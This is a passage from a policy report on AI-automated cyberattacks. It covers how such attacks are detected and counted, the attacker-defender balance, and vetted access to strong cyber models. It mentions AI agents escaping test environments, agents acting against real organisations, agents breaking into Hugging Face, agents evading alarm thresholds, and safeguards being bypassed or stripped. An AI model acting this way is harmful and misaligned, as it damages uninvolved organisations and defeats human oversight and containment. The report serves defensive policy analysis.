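Suppose Harrow Freight hires investigators after the attack. They find that someone entered through the document server, used an administrator's password and reached the payroll system. Either a person or an AI agent could have done all this.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice of 5 December, lists some behaviour that suggests an agent: faster decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and use of newly discovered passwords. ("Super intelligence" is the notice's term for the AI in ARTEX and similar scaffolds.) These signs are useful but not conclusive, because ordinary attack scripts are also fast and an attacker can slow an agent down. ARTEX also leaves its own traces, though attackers can alter some of them.

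Investigators are most likely to recognise an automated attack when the attacker is careless and uses a well-known tool. The NCSC says that today's attack scaffolds are noisy and easy to detect, but that future ones may be stealthier. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their behaviour, stay below alarm thresholds and blend in with the legitimate agents on a company's network. If they are right, recognised cases could fall while automated attacks increase.

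The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Figures on how attackers get in do little to show whether attacks are automated. In large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or misuse of a valid account, according to Constantin. These incidents may still have been automated, because the models that escaped from tests also mostly used familiar methods.

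AI companies can see more, but only on their own services. Egan and Nie (2026) point out in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* that Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the group used its platform, where a team watches for abuse. They argue that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack involved new AI capabilities. The gap is widest for open-weight models. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, with DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models well ahead.

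Companies also have reasons to publish some cases and not others. By reporting a foiled spy campaign, a company advertises both its model's strength and the quality of its monitoring. A developer that does not look for misuse has nothing to report, so people may wrongly assume that its models are not being misused.

The number of copies of a tool doesn't show how many attacks it has been used in. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. A later count found 8,427, according to ThreatRoundup, but it covered every panel seen between 1 June and 24 November, including some that belonged to researchers and authorised testers. Of those panels, 7,596 first appeared after the original code was removed on 8 October, which shows that the removal did little to stop the spread.

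The opposite mistake is to blame AI when none was involved. Failures at Microsoft 365, US air traffic control and several large banks began around the time of the FBI's November alert. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking any of them to the tool. Egan and Nie recall the crash of Australia's online census in 2016, when officials and the public suspected a foreign state. Investigators took months to trace it to poor preparation and an amateur attack.

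### Ways to collect better evidence

The simplest way for governments to learn whether attacks are automated is to add a question about AI to the incident reports that victims already file. The answers would show which sectors AI-assisted attacks hit and how their number changes. The question would cost little to add, but victims would have to answer it during a crisis, long before they know the answer. A 2022 US law gives operators of essential services 72 hours to report an incident, while organisations take an average of eight months to identify and contain a breach, according to Egan and Nie.

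Small errors could also distort the count badly. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 organisations report attacks, 100 of which involved AI. If victims recognise 20 per cent of these and wrongly blame AI for 2 per cent of the other 900, the total is 38 reported AI attacks (20 + 18), and nearly half of them are false. If victims learn to recognise 60 per cent the next year, the total rises to 78 even though the attacks have not changed. Victims will go through a similar period of learning with any new reporting field.

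A useful incident-reporting form would let organisations answer "unknown" when asked whether AI was used, include a field for the basis of their answer and require an update when the investigation ends. It should distinguish between AI that gave advice, carried out single steps or linked steps together, and include a box for agents that acted without an attacker directing them. Near-miss reporting, an issue in the UK's cyber security bill, would also cover failed attacks.

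Egan and Nie want a permanent US board to investigate the most important incidents in depth. Their model is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which exposed avoidable errors by Microsoft after Chinese hackers broke into US government email in 2023. The Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. The new board would have full-time experts and the power to demand evidence, which the old one lacked. It would cost more per case than a form and could study only a few cases, probably the most conspicuous. Its findings would therefore be more useful for understanding how AI attacks work than for estimating how common they are.

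A law could require AI developers to report misuse of their models, which they now do voluntarily. Developers can provide information that victims lack, namely the instructions an attacker gave, the steps the model took and how often a person intervened. Reporting would take staff time, and it would reduce users' privacy because developers would have to examine accounts and pass information to the state. The threshold for reporting would need to be high enough to exclude security researchers' ordinary work.

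The resulting figures would mostly reflect misuse at the developers that monitor best. A company that doubled its monitoring team might appear to have twice as much crime. The reports would largely miss attacks that use open-weight models on the attackers' own machines, and they could also point to the wrong people. Greig reported that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal access credentials for AI models, then using those credentials to pay for further thefts. In such a case, the developer's records would lead first to the victim whose credentials were stolen.

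Many industries run centres through which companies warn each other about threats, and the US government has proposed one for AI (an AI-ISAC). Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a global body, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, to combine signals from model developers, cloud companies and others, as well as a common format for alerts. Pooled records could reveal when an attacker splits work between several models, as the attacker did in the Mexican case.

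A centre could also estimate how many campaigns everyone has missed, using the method biologists use to count fish. Suppose developers report 60 campaigns, victims report 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The developers have caught 12 of the victims' 40, or 30 per cent. If they catch the same share of all campaigns, the total is about 200 (60/0.3). The two lists together contain 88, so about 112 have been missed. The estimate will be too low if conspicuous campaigns tend to appear on both lists, which seems likely.

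The main problem is that companies fear lawsuits or penalties over what they share. A 2015 US law protects them, but in February 2026 it was running on a temporary extension to September, and Egan and Nie urged Congress to renew it for the long term. A centre could also count one campaign several times if several members saw it and the centre did not match their reports carefully. An American centre would also learn little from the Chinese developers whose models are the most common in ARTEX attacks.

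A **honeypot** is a decoy system that looks worth attacking. Legitimate users have no reason to enter it, so almost any activity there is suspicious. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose decoys built to attract AI agents and record how they behave. This evidence would not depend on victims or AI companies, and would cover attackers who use open-weight models. Organisations that already run honeypots could start collecting data on agents fairly cheaply. Decoys that can keep an agent engaged throughout an intrusion would cost more to build and maintain. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund the research.

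Honeypots mostly catch attackers who search the internet for any weak system. A group like GTG-1002, which picks its targets, may never encounter one, and a capable agent may learn to recognise decoys and leave. A rise in visits could also come from security researchers or from developers' tests that have escaped their test environments. To distinguish these visits from attacks, the honeypot's operator would also need the developers' records.

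## Does automation favour attackers or defenders?

Governments have good reason to slow the spread of capable models if AI helps attackers more than defenders. If defenders gain more, the same restrictions leave software less secure than it could be. It is hard to determine which side gains more because both use the same methods, such as automated searches for flaws. Bengio and colleagues leave the question open, but say the outcome depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards for using AI.

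*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for an attackers' advantage and nine for a defenders' advantage. According to a summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, there is no single answer because attackers and defenders have too many different goals.

### The case for attackers

A defender has to close every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by a group of US experts, adds that AI shortens attackers' work more easily than defenders'. AI can reduce the steps needed for reconnaissance, finding flaws and deceiving staff. Checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches are harder to speed up because they involve other people and live systems.

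Mistakes also do less harm to attackers than to defenders. Suppose an AI tool works 95 per cent of the time. A gang that tries it on 100 companies fails at five and loses very little. A hospital that lets it install 100 patches unsupervised may break five systems. Because patients may depend on one of those systems, the hospital has to do testing that the gang can skip.

Old systems add to the attackers' advantage. Some machines never get a patch because their maker has stopped supporting them or their owner cannot tolerate the downtime.

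Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They rated AI's effect on each step of attack and defence, from none to large-scale use. They found that defenders were using AI to detect threats, but rarely to decide which flaws mattered or to fix them. This is less true now, since software makers have used AI to find and fix flaws on a large scale in 2026. Caleb Withers, in a report for the US think tank CNAS (2025), argues that AI has helped defenders more in the past but that increasingly autonomous systems could reverse this.

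### The case for defenders

Software makers can search their own code for flaws before release, and one fix removes a flaw for every user who installs the update. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find. An older Anthropic model had led to 22 fixes.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have profited from flaws that people could find but machines could not. An attacker could spend months of expert work finding one such flaw, while Mozilla had to guard against all of them. Cheap machine search removes this advantage if the number of flaws is limited, and Mozilla thinks it is. The model it used found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests that there is no large hidden class of flaws that humans could not find.

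Mozilla did not disclose how severe the 271 flaws were, so the count is a poor measure of the danger avoided. Software may also come to contain more flaws. Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used programs.

The idea that a limited number of flaws eventually helps defenders is older than these models. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) traces it to a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. Extra investment helps attackers when both sides invest little and defenders when both invest a lot. To see why, suppose a program has 20 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can then use 20 × *p* × (1 −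 *p*) flaws on average, a number that rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.2 |

Better tools make the program less safe until both sides find half the flaws, and safer after that. But the model assumes that defenders improve as fast as attackers. If the attacker's chance of finding each flaw rises to 90 per cent while the defender's stays at 10 per cent, the attacker can use about 16 flaws. Murphy and Stone also point out that real software keeps changing, and that even a security fix can introduce a new flaw.

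Defenders have a further advantage once an intruder is inside, because they can watch the whole network while the intruder starts with one machine and risks detection at every step. *Deception and Detection* (Maschmeyer, 2025) builds on this to argue that AI favours defenders more broadly, since it is good at the pattern recognition they need and bad at the creative deception attackers need. Maschmeyer's later article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *AI in Cyber Conflict*, uses the Hugging Face break-in as an example. OpenAI's agents took some 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face's own AI agents noticed them. OpenAI's agents still got in and copied private code, so detection limited the damage but did not prevent it.

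The claim that AI deceives badly is also too broad. Guo and colleagues found that criminals already use AI on a large scale for phishing and deepfakes. Maschmeyer's argument is more convincing for spies who must stay hidden in a closely monitored network for months. Figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, do not yet show defenders gaining an advantage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that victims detected 52 per cent of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43 per cent, but the median time an intruder went unnoticed rose from 11 days to 14.

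### Measuring the race to patch

For any one flaw, a formula shows which side is gaining:

**exposure window = max(0, time to patch − time to exploit)**

Both times are measured from the day the maker publishes the patch. Time to patch ends when the owner installs it, and time to exploit ends when a working exploit exists. The "max" sets the window to zero when the owner patches first. For Harrow Freight, the window is 29 days minus 11, or 18 days, as in the earlier example.

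Now suppose that AI speeds up both sides:

| | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | 30 days | 1 day | −29 days |
| Time to patch | 45 days | 20 days | −25 days |
| Exposure window | 15 days | 19 days | +4 days |

The defenders have more than halved their patching time but are still worse off, because the attackers saved four more days than the defenders did. The defenders would have to patch within 16 days to get back to 15 days of exposure, and within one day to have none. However, attackers who wait for the patch can get at most one day faster, so almost any further improvement by the defenders will shorten the exposure.

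The problem is different when attackers find the flaw before the maker publishes a patch, because time to exploit is then negative. If they have an exploit seven days before the patch and the owner takes 20 days to install it, the system is exposed for 27 days. Installing the patch immediately would still leave seven days of exposure, which only the maker can remove, by finding the flaw sooner.

Google found that the mean time to exploit a flaw, counted from the release of its patch, fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The mean can be negative even if most exploits come after the patch. For example, it is −7 days if attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and one flaw 115 days before it. The figure also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits.

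Patching has become slower. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which the average time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Combining these averages with Google's gives an exposure of about 33 days in 2024 and 50 in 2025. Slower patching accounts for 11 of the 17 extra days. The calculation is rough because Google and Verizon studied different sets of flaws.

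*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) draws on more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Four weeks after CISA listed flaws as under attack, 35 per cent of the affected instances were still open, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. Defenders were working as fast as before but had far more to repair, and AI-driven discovery of flaws is likely to increase the backlog.

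AI's contribution to these trends is less clear. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, and that exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon's announcement says that AI is shrinking the time defenders have from months to hours. But according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, the study's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to defenders falling behind on patches than to AI. Kutscher likewise does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Most of the fall in time to exploit had happened by 2024, before models could do much of the work of exploiting flaws. The 2025 data therefore show that defenders were already in a weak position when the strongest models arrived.

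### Why defenders adopt AI more slowly

Bengio and colleagues say that the lack of a standard way to check the quality of AI security tools is a barrier only for defenders. An electricity company needs to know that a tool will not shut down a substation by mistake. The National Academies say that generative models have no firm guarantees about their behaviour and that even experts cannot always predict it. The company must therefore run its own trials or wait, while a criminal can download the tool and try it without such assurance.

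Bureaucracy slows defenders further. Maschmeyer argues that many organisations treat security as a matter of compliance, with costly procedures that cannot keep up with rapid change. Defenders' AI tools also need protection, because an attacker who takes over a tool with wide network access gains that access too.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the July break-in, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. Vetted access is one proposed remedy.

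These barriers are lower for tasks whose results people can check before acting on them. A developer can confirm a reported flaw and test the repair before changing a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 per cent. Automation is therefore likely to speed up finding flaws and drafting repairs before it speeds up installation, and systems stay exposed until the repairs are installed.

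### Different stages, different organisations

The advantage shifts between attackers and defenders during the attack lifecycle. Nobody has measured the balance at each stage, so the table gives judgements based on the arguments above.

| Stage | Likely to gain more | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Attackers | AI sorts public information quickly, and defenders can hide little of it |
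| Finding vulnerabilities | Defenders in maintained software, attackers in abandoned software | Makers can search their code before release, but nobody repairs abandoned code |
| Building an exploit | Attackers | A patch helps them find the flaw before owners have installed it |
| Deceiving staff | Attackers | AI produces convincing messages and voices cheaply |
| Lateral movement | Defenders who monitor their networks | Each move is a chance to catch the intruder |
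| Staying hidden | Defenders, except on unmonitored devices | AI can search large volumes of activity for unusual patterns |

The exception in the last row matters for espionage because routers and similar devices often cannot run standard monitoring software, which leaves AI without records to analyse. Kutscher reports that one type of malware stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days.

Organisations differ even more than stages do. Murphy and Stone distinguish "leading-edge" organisations, which can invest heavily in security and change quickly, from "trailing-edge" ones, which rely on old software and have too few security staff. They argue that the usual debate applies mainly to leading-edge organisations. New defensive tools do not help companies that never install them. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates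 within two weeks. In the worked example, returning exposure to its earlier level required patching within 16 days, so most of the businesses surveyed had not set a target that would achieve this.

Many weakly defended companies have been safe because attacking them was unprofitable. Suppose an attack on one such company, Harrow Freight, costs $8,000 in skilled labour and has a 5 per cent chance of earning a $100,000 ransom. The expected return is $5,000, so a rational gang leaves Harrow alone. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes worthwhile even though Harrow's security is no worse.

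Large, well-funded organisations can still have poor security. In March 2017 the US credit agency Equifax learned of a critical software flaw and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, auditors had told Equifax to automate its patching and keep a proper list of its systems. AI could help with both jobs, but Equifax had not acted on the auditors' advice.

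Organisations that lag in security benefit when their suppliers improve. If a company moves its email to a large cloud provider, for example, that provider's security team protects it. But Murphy and Stone argue that most companies also run their own software and equipment, which no supplier will patch for them.

### A dangerous transition, then safer software

The National Academies, Guo and colleagues, and Maschmeyer all hold some version of the view that attackers will gain first and defenders later. Anthropic also expects defenders to benefit more in the end, after a transition that may be "tumultuous", but it sells AI models and so has an interest in that forecast.

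In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan points to a precedent from the 2000s, when easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit caused similar alarm before becoming standard equipment for both attackers and defenders. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those tools still needed a person to choose and direct each step.

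Automation will favour defenders only under certain conditions. CSET's summary says that AI must perform defensive tasks reliably and that defenders must keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. The National Academies add sustained investment, better measurement of AI capabilities, and incentives for companies to improve their security. They think that restrictions on models may allow time for this but will not last. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that the spread of strong capabilities to cheap models does not by itself determine whether attackers or defenders gain.

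None of these forecasts gives a reliable length for the transition, and it will not end for everyone at once. Firefox's April update fixed 271 flaws for users who installed it, but made anyone still running the old version easier to attack, because attackers could use the fixes to find its flaws.

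## Should the strongest models go only to vetted users?

Restricting the strongest hacking abilities to vetted users gives defenders a lead of months over attackers. Under vetted access, a developer gives a model, or its full cyber abilities, only to people and organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. Everyone else gets a weaker model or one with stricter safeguards. The policy makes sense if defenders use the lead to repair software, but it fails if vetting takes up most of that time.

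### From application to supervised use

Suppose the company that makes Harrow Freight's document server wants to attack its own product with Claude before criminals do. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of late 2026, the company needs no approval to review code or patch known flaws, but it must apply for one of three tiers to do riskier work.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
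|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, building exploits and attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None |

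An administrator applies for the whole company and gives its legal name, address and registration number. An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Defense Access, the company also describes its security work. It declares that staff need more than a password to sign in and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let programs use the model) at least every seven days.

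Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and evidence of experience. An established testing firm can qualify if it was recently credited with discovering a catalogued flaw. A small firm without such a record needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and a sample of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

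On most business plans, an administrator then switches on the new abilities for the staff who need them. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' inputs and outputs for 30 days, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Automated checks flag suspicious use, and Anthropic's staff review the flags. The company can withdraw access at any time, and in every tier it forbids extortion and mass destruction of data.

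Much of this vetting relies on applicants' own statements. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in public registers, but it asks companies to attest to their own security controls. Its software enforces only some of those controls, such as the rules on API keys.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which initially gave Claude Mythos Preview to a short list of organisations. These included partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits (*Claude Project Glasswing*). On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect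 more than 100 million people.

Anthropic then widened access in stages:

- On 9 June it announced Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that its safeguards pass some risky cyber requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.
- On 21 August it let business customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions.
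- On 6 October it opened the three tiers to applicants, including access to Mythos models.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the August step. Most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user try to steer the model towards an attack. A customer who can only receive a patch has much less opportunity to do that. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their own products on the same principle.

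By November, Anthropic was selling the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2 and to vetted users as Mythos 5.2. Vetting now determines which safeguards a user faces, so anyone who bypasses Fable's safeguards gains access to capabilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. The problem extends to cheaper models. With its safeguards off, the generally available Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent on a cyber test, compared with 61.7 per cent for the restricted Mythos 5.1.

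OpenAI began with a wider group of users than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI added levels to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, giving users who passed stricter identity checks access to stronger capabilities, while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations. In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced testing.

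The tiers loosen different safeguards. At launch, Blue removed GPT-5.6 Sol's screening of cyber requests, and Red gave access to models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each model carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
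| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures measure willingness to help with the riskiest requests, not skill, so Blue may help more with everyday defence than 2 per cent suggests. On ExploitBench, under the standard run-length limit, Sol with Blue access was better at building exploits than GPT-5.6-Cyber. Since it refused nearly all advanced requests in the other test, its behaviour probably depends heavily on how the task is presented.

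OpenAI has since become stricter with its newest models. Blue users of GPT-6.2 Astra get the same safeguards as everyone else, and Red members need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Code review, patching known flaws, sorting alerts | Code review, patching, planning for threats |
| Independent researchers | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
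| Building exploits for authorised tests | Red Team Access, organisations only | Daybreak Red, organisations only |
| Security work for clients | Separate approval for each service | Separate partner programme |

Both companies therefore help ordinary users repair flaws but give them little help looking for new ones. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, gave the example of a student who asks Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in software. Fable 5 refuses and Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*.

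### The case for a head start

Anthropic argues that early access lets the makers of important software fix flaws before similar models reach criminals. A few well-chosen partners can protect many people. Harrow Freight, for example, does not need Mythos itself if the maker of its document server has it. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) go further in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, arguing that defenders should build attacking agents of their own. They regard attacks by AI agents as inevitable, because criminals can strip the safeguards from open-weight models and try thousands of targets until a few attempts pay. They add that ordinary scanning finds flaws but is poor at predicting how attackers will use them.

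Their plan has three parts. Researchers would first build tests that cover the whole attack lifecycle. They would then train agents to find flaws in real software, rather than to follow workflows written by people, as many current systems do. Finally, the attacking agents would stay inside audited cyber ranges, and developers would use the findings to train separate agents for defence only. In a copy of Harrow's network, for example, an attacking agent might use a stored password to get from the document server to payroll. Harrow's defensive agent would then learn to look for such passwords and watch that route.

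The plan relies on ranges to contain the agents, but in July agents in AISI's range tests acted against real organisations. It is also hard to guarantee that an agent is "defensive-only", because one that can find flaws in Harrow's software can find them in other companies' software. Zhuo and colleagues argue that attackers can cheaply retrain a model to remove its safeguards. If so, attackers could do the same to a defensive agent they had downloaded. The plan looks more workable if developers keep the defensive agents on their own computers and control what users receive, as Anthropic does with its code scans.

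### Who chooses the defenders?

Vetted access leaves most defenders out, at least at first. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one for every thousand likely to need access.

Both companies have responded with subsidies. Anthropic is offering $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help for groups such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that none of the $1 billion is cash. A utility with no security staff may benefit more from the training than from credits for a tool its employees have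 no time to use.

Organisations outside the United States, such as hospitals, could also lose a model they rely on because of a decision in Washington. Glasswing reached more than 15 countries, but later in June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When Anthropic regained permission to offer Mythos 5, it restored access for a set of US organisations. Open-weight models do not carry this risk, and Moonshot argues that they let more organisations check their own software, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

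Selective access also gives AI companies power over the security industry. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's launch partners, and early access to a stronger model can be a commercial advantage. Anthropic has since published its criteria for access and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which makes favouritism harder to hide, but it can still withdraw access at its sole discretion. An independent appeals process would be a reasonable safeguard for companies whose business depends on access.

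Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of CSET object to leaving so much to companies. In *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026), they argue that AI companies have reason to limit their own liability but not to secure a whole country. They want the US government to lead, because much of the urgent work, such as patching fragile equipment, has little to do with AI.

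Identity checks can confirm who an applicant is but cannot rule out that the applicant will misuse the model or that someone will steal the account. Criminals using ARTEX already steal credentials for AI models. Letting in more defenders therefore makes misuse more likely. If each approved organisation had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 18 per cent with 200 organisations (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). With 200,000 organisations, we would expect about 200 losses a year.

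Tiers reduce this conflict because the largest group gets the less dangerous abilities. Other rules make stolen credentials less useful. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and it accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. None of these measures stops a dishonest employee with a valid account, so the developer has to catch that person through monitoring.

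Strict safeguards also block honest researchers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from frontier models in August. Anthropic warns that even approved users may still face some refusals. Approval can come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took four days. A victim that applied for Defense Access on the first day would wait until the attack was half over, and Red Team Access would arrive after it ended. Organisations that expect to need these tools should apply before an incident.

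### How long the head start lasts

The head start ends when attackers can use a comparable model without effective safeguards. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to reach the level of Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in general ability cover a similar range. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its combined index. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi judged that model to be at least four months behind and probably six. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train towards public questions, even by accident.

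The lag in cyber ability depends on the task. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so, though it succeeded less often. CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. K3 was much further behind on browser exploits, but that gap may not have lasted long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 29 October report that GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This shows that some of the exploit-building ability behind Glasswing had spread beyond vetted users within seven months of the programme's launch. Because the two tests differ, it does not show that GLM 5.3 had caught up with Mythos.

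A lead of that length helps only those who get access early. Suppose the lead lasts 180 days from Glasswing's launch. The maker of Harrow's document server needs 60 days to find and fix the server's flaws, and Harrow takes another 30 days to install the patches.

| When the maker gets access | Harrow is protected | Compared with the end of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| April, as a Glasswing partner (day 0) | Day 90 | 90 days early |
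| August, through code scans (about day 135) | Day 225 | 45 days late |
| October, through the application tiers (about day 180) | Day 270 | 90 days late |

The repair times are invented, but the access dates come from Anthropic's stages. If a developer widens access slowly, the head start can run out before most defenders benefit. The case for restriction is therefore stronger when the developer sets the next stages in advance and gives software makers access before companies like Harrow get it.

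Part of the lead may last longer. Fogelson and colleagues show mathematically that cheap models catch up on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score, but may never catch up on a measure without one. Suppose a frontier model's success rate on a fixed set of tasks rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent while a cheap model's rises from 90 to 99 per cent. The gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 0.9, but the cheap model still fails ten times as often.

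Once a cheap model can reliably break into a small company's old software, a gang gains little from a better one, so restricting the strongest models no longer protects that company. A spy agency looking for new flaws in a well-defended system may keep benefiting from every improvement. Restrictions could therefore protect well-defended systems for longer than they protect small companies.

### Copying hacking skills, and leaving them out

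Competitors can shorten the lead by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. How much distillation contributed to Kimi K3 is disputed. Thezvi calls it "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for the model's weakness at exploits. A plausible explanation is that public American models refuse most exploit work, so a model trained on their answers learns to write code but not much about attacking it. If so, refusals and vetted access also keep dangerous answers out of competitors' training data.

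Restricting access would be less useful if Moonshot's progress has other explanations. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Vetting users would not slow whatever part of the progress came from computing power.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved quickly at exploiting software flaws. In October, three months after K3, Moonshot tested two versions of it on real flaws. One had trained on cyberattack material. Moonshot released the other, for which it had removed that material from the training data and from the practice environments where the model learns by trial and error.

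| Model | Score on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open model | 85.7% |

The version with the material shows that American refusals and vetting did not stop Moonshot from building a model that is good at exploits. Some of the training material could have come from other models' answers, so this does not settle the dispute over distillation.

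Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Zhuo and colleagues had predicted this kind of result in February, arguing that filtering data leaves a model's general ability to reason about code intact and that an agent can look up what it has not learned. The loss is smaller for an attacker who can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two tries would succeed 96 per cent of the time with the released model and 99 per cent with the model that kept the material.

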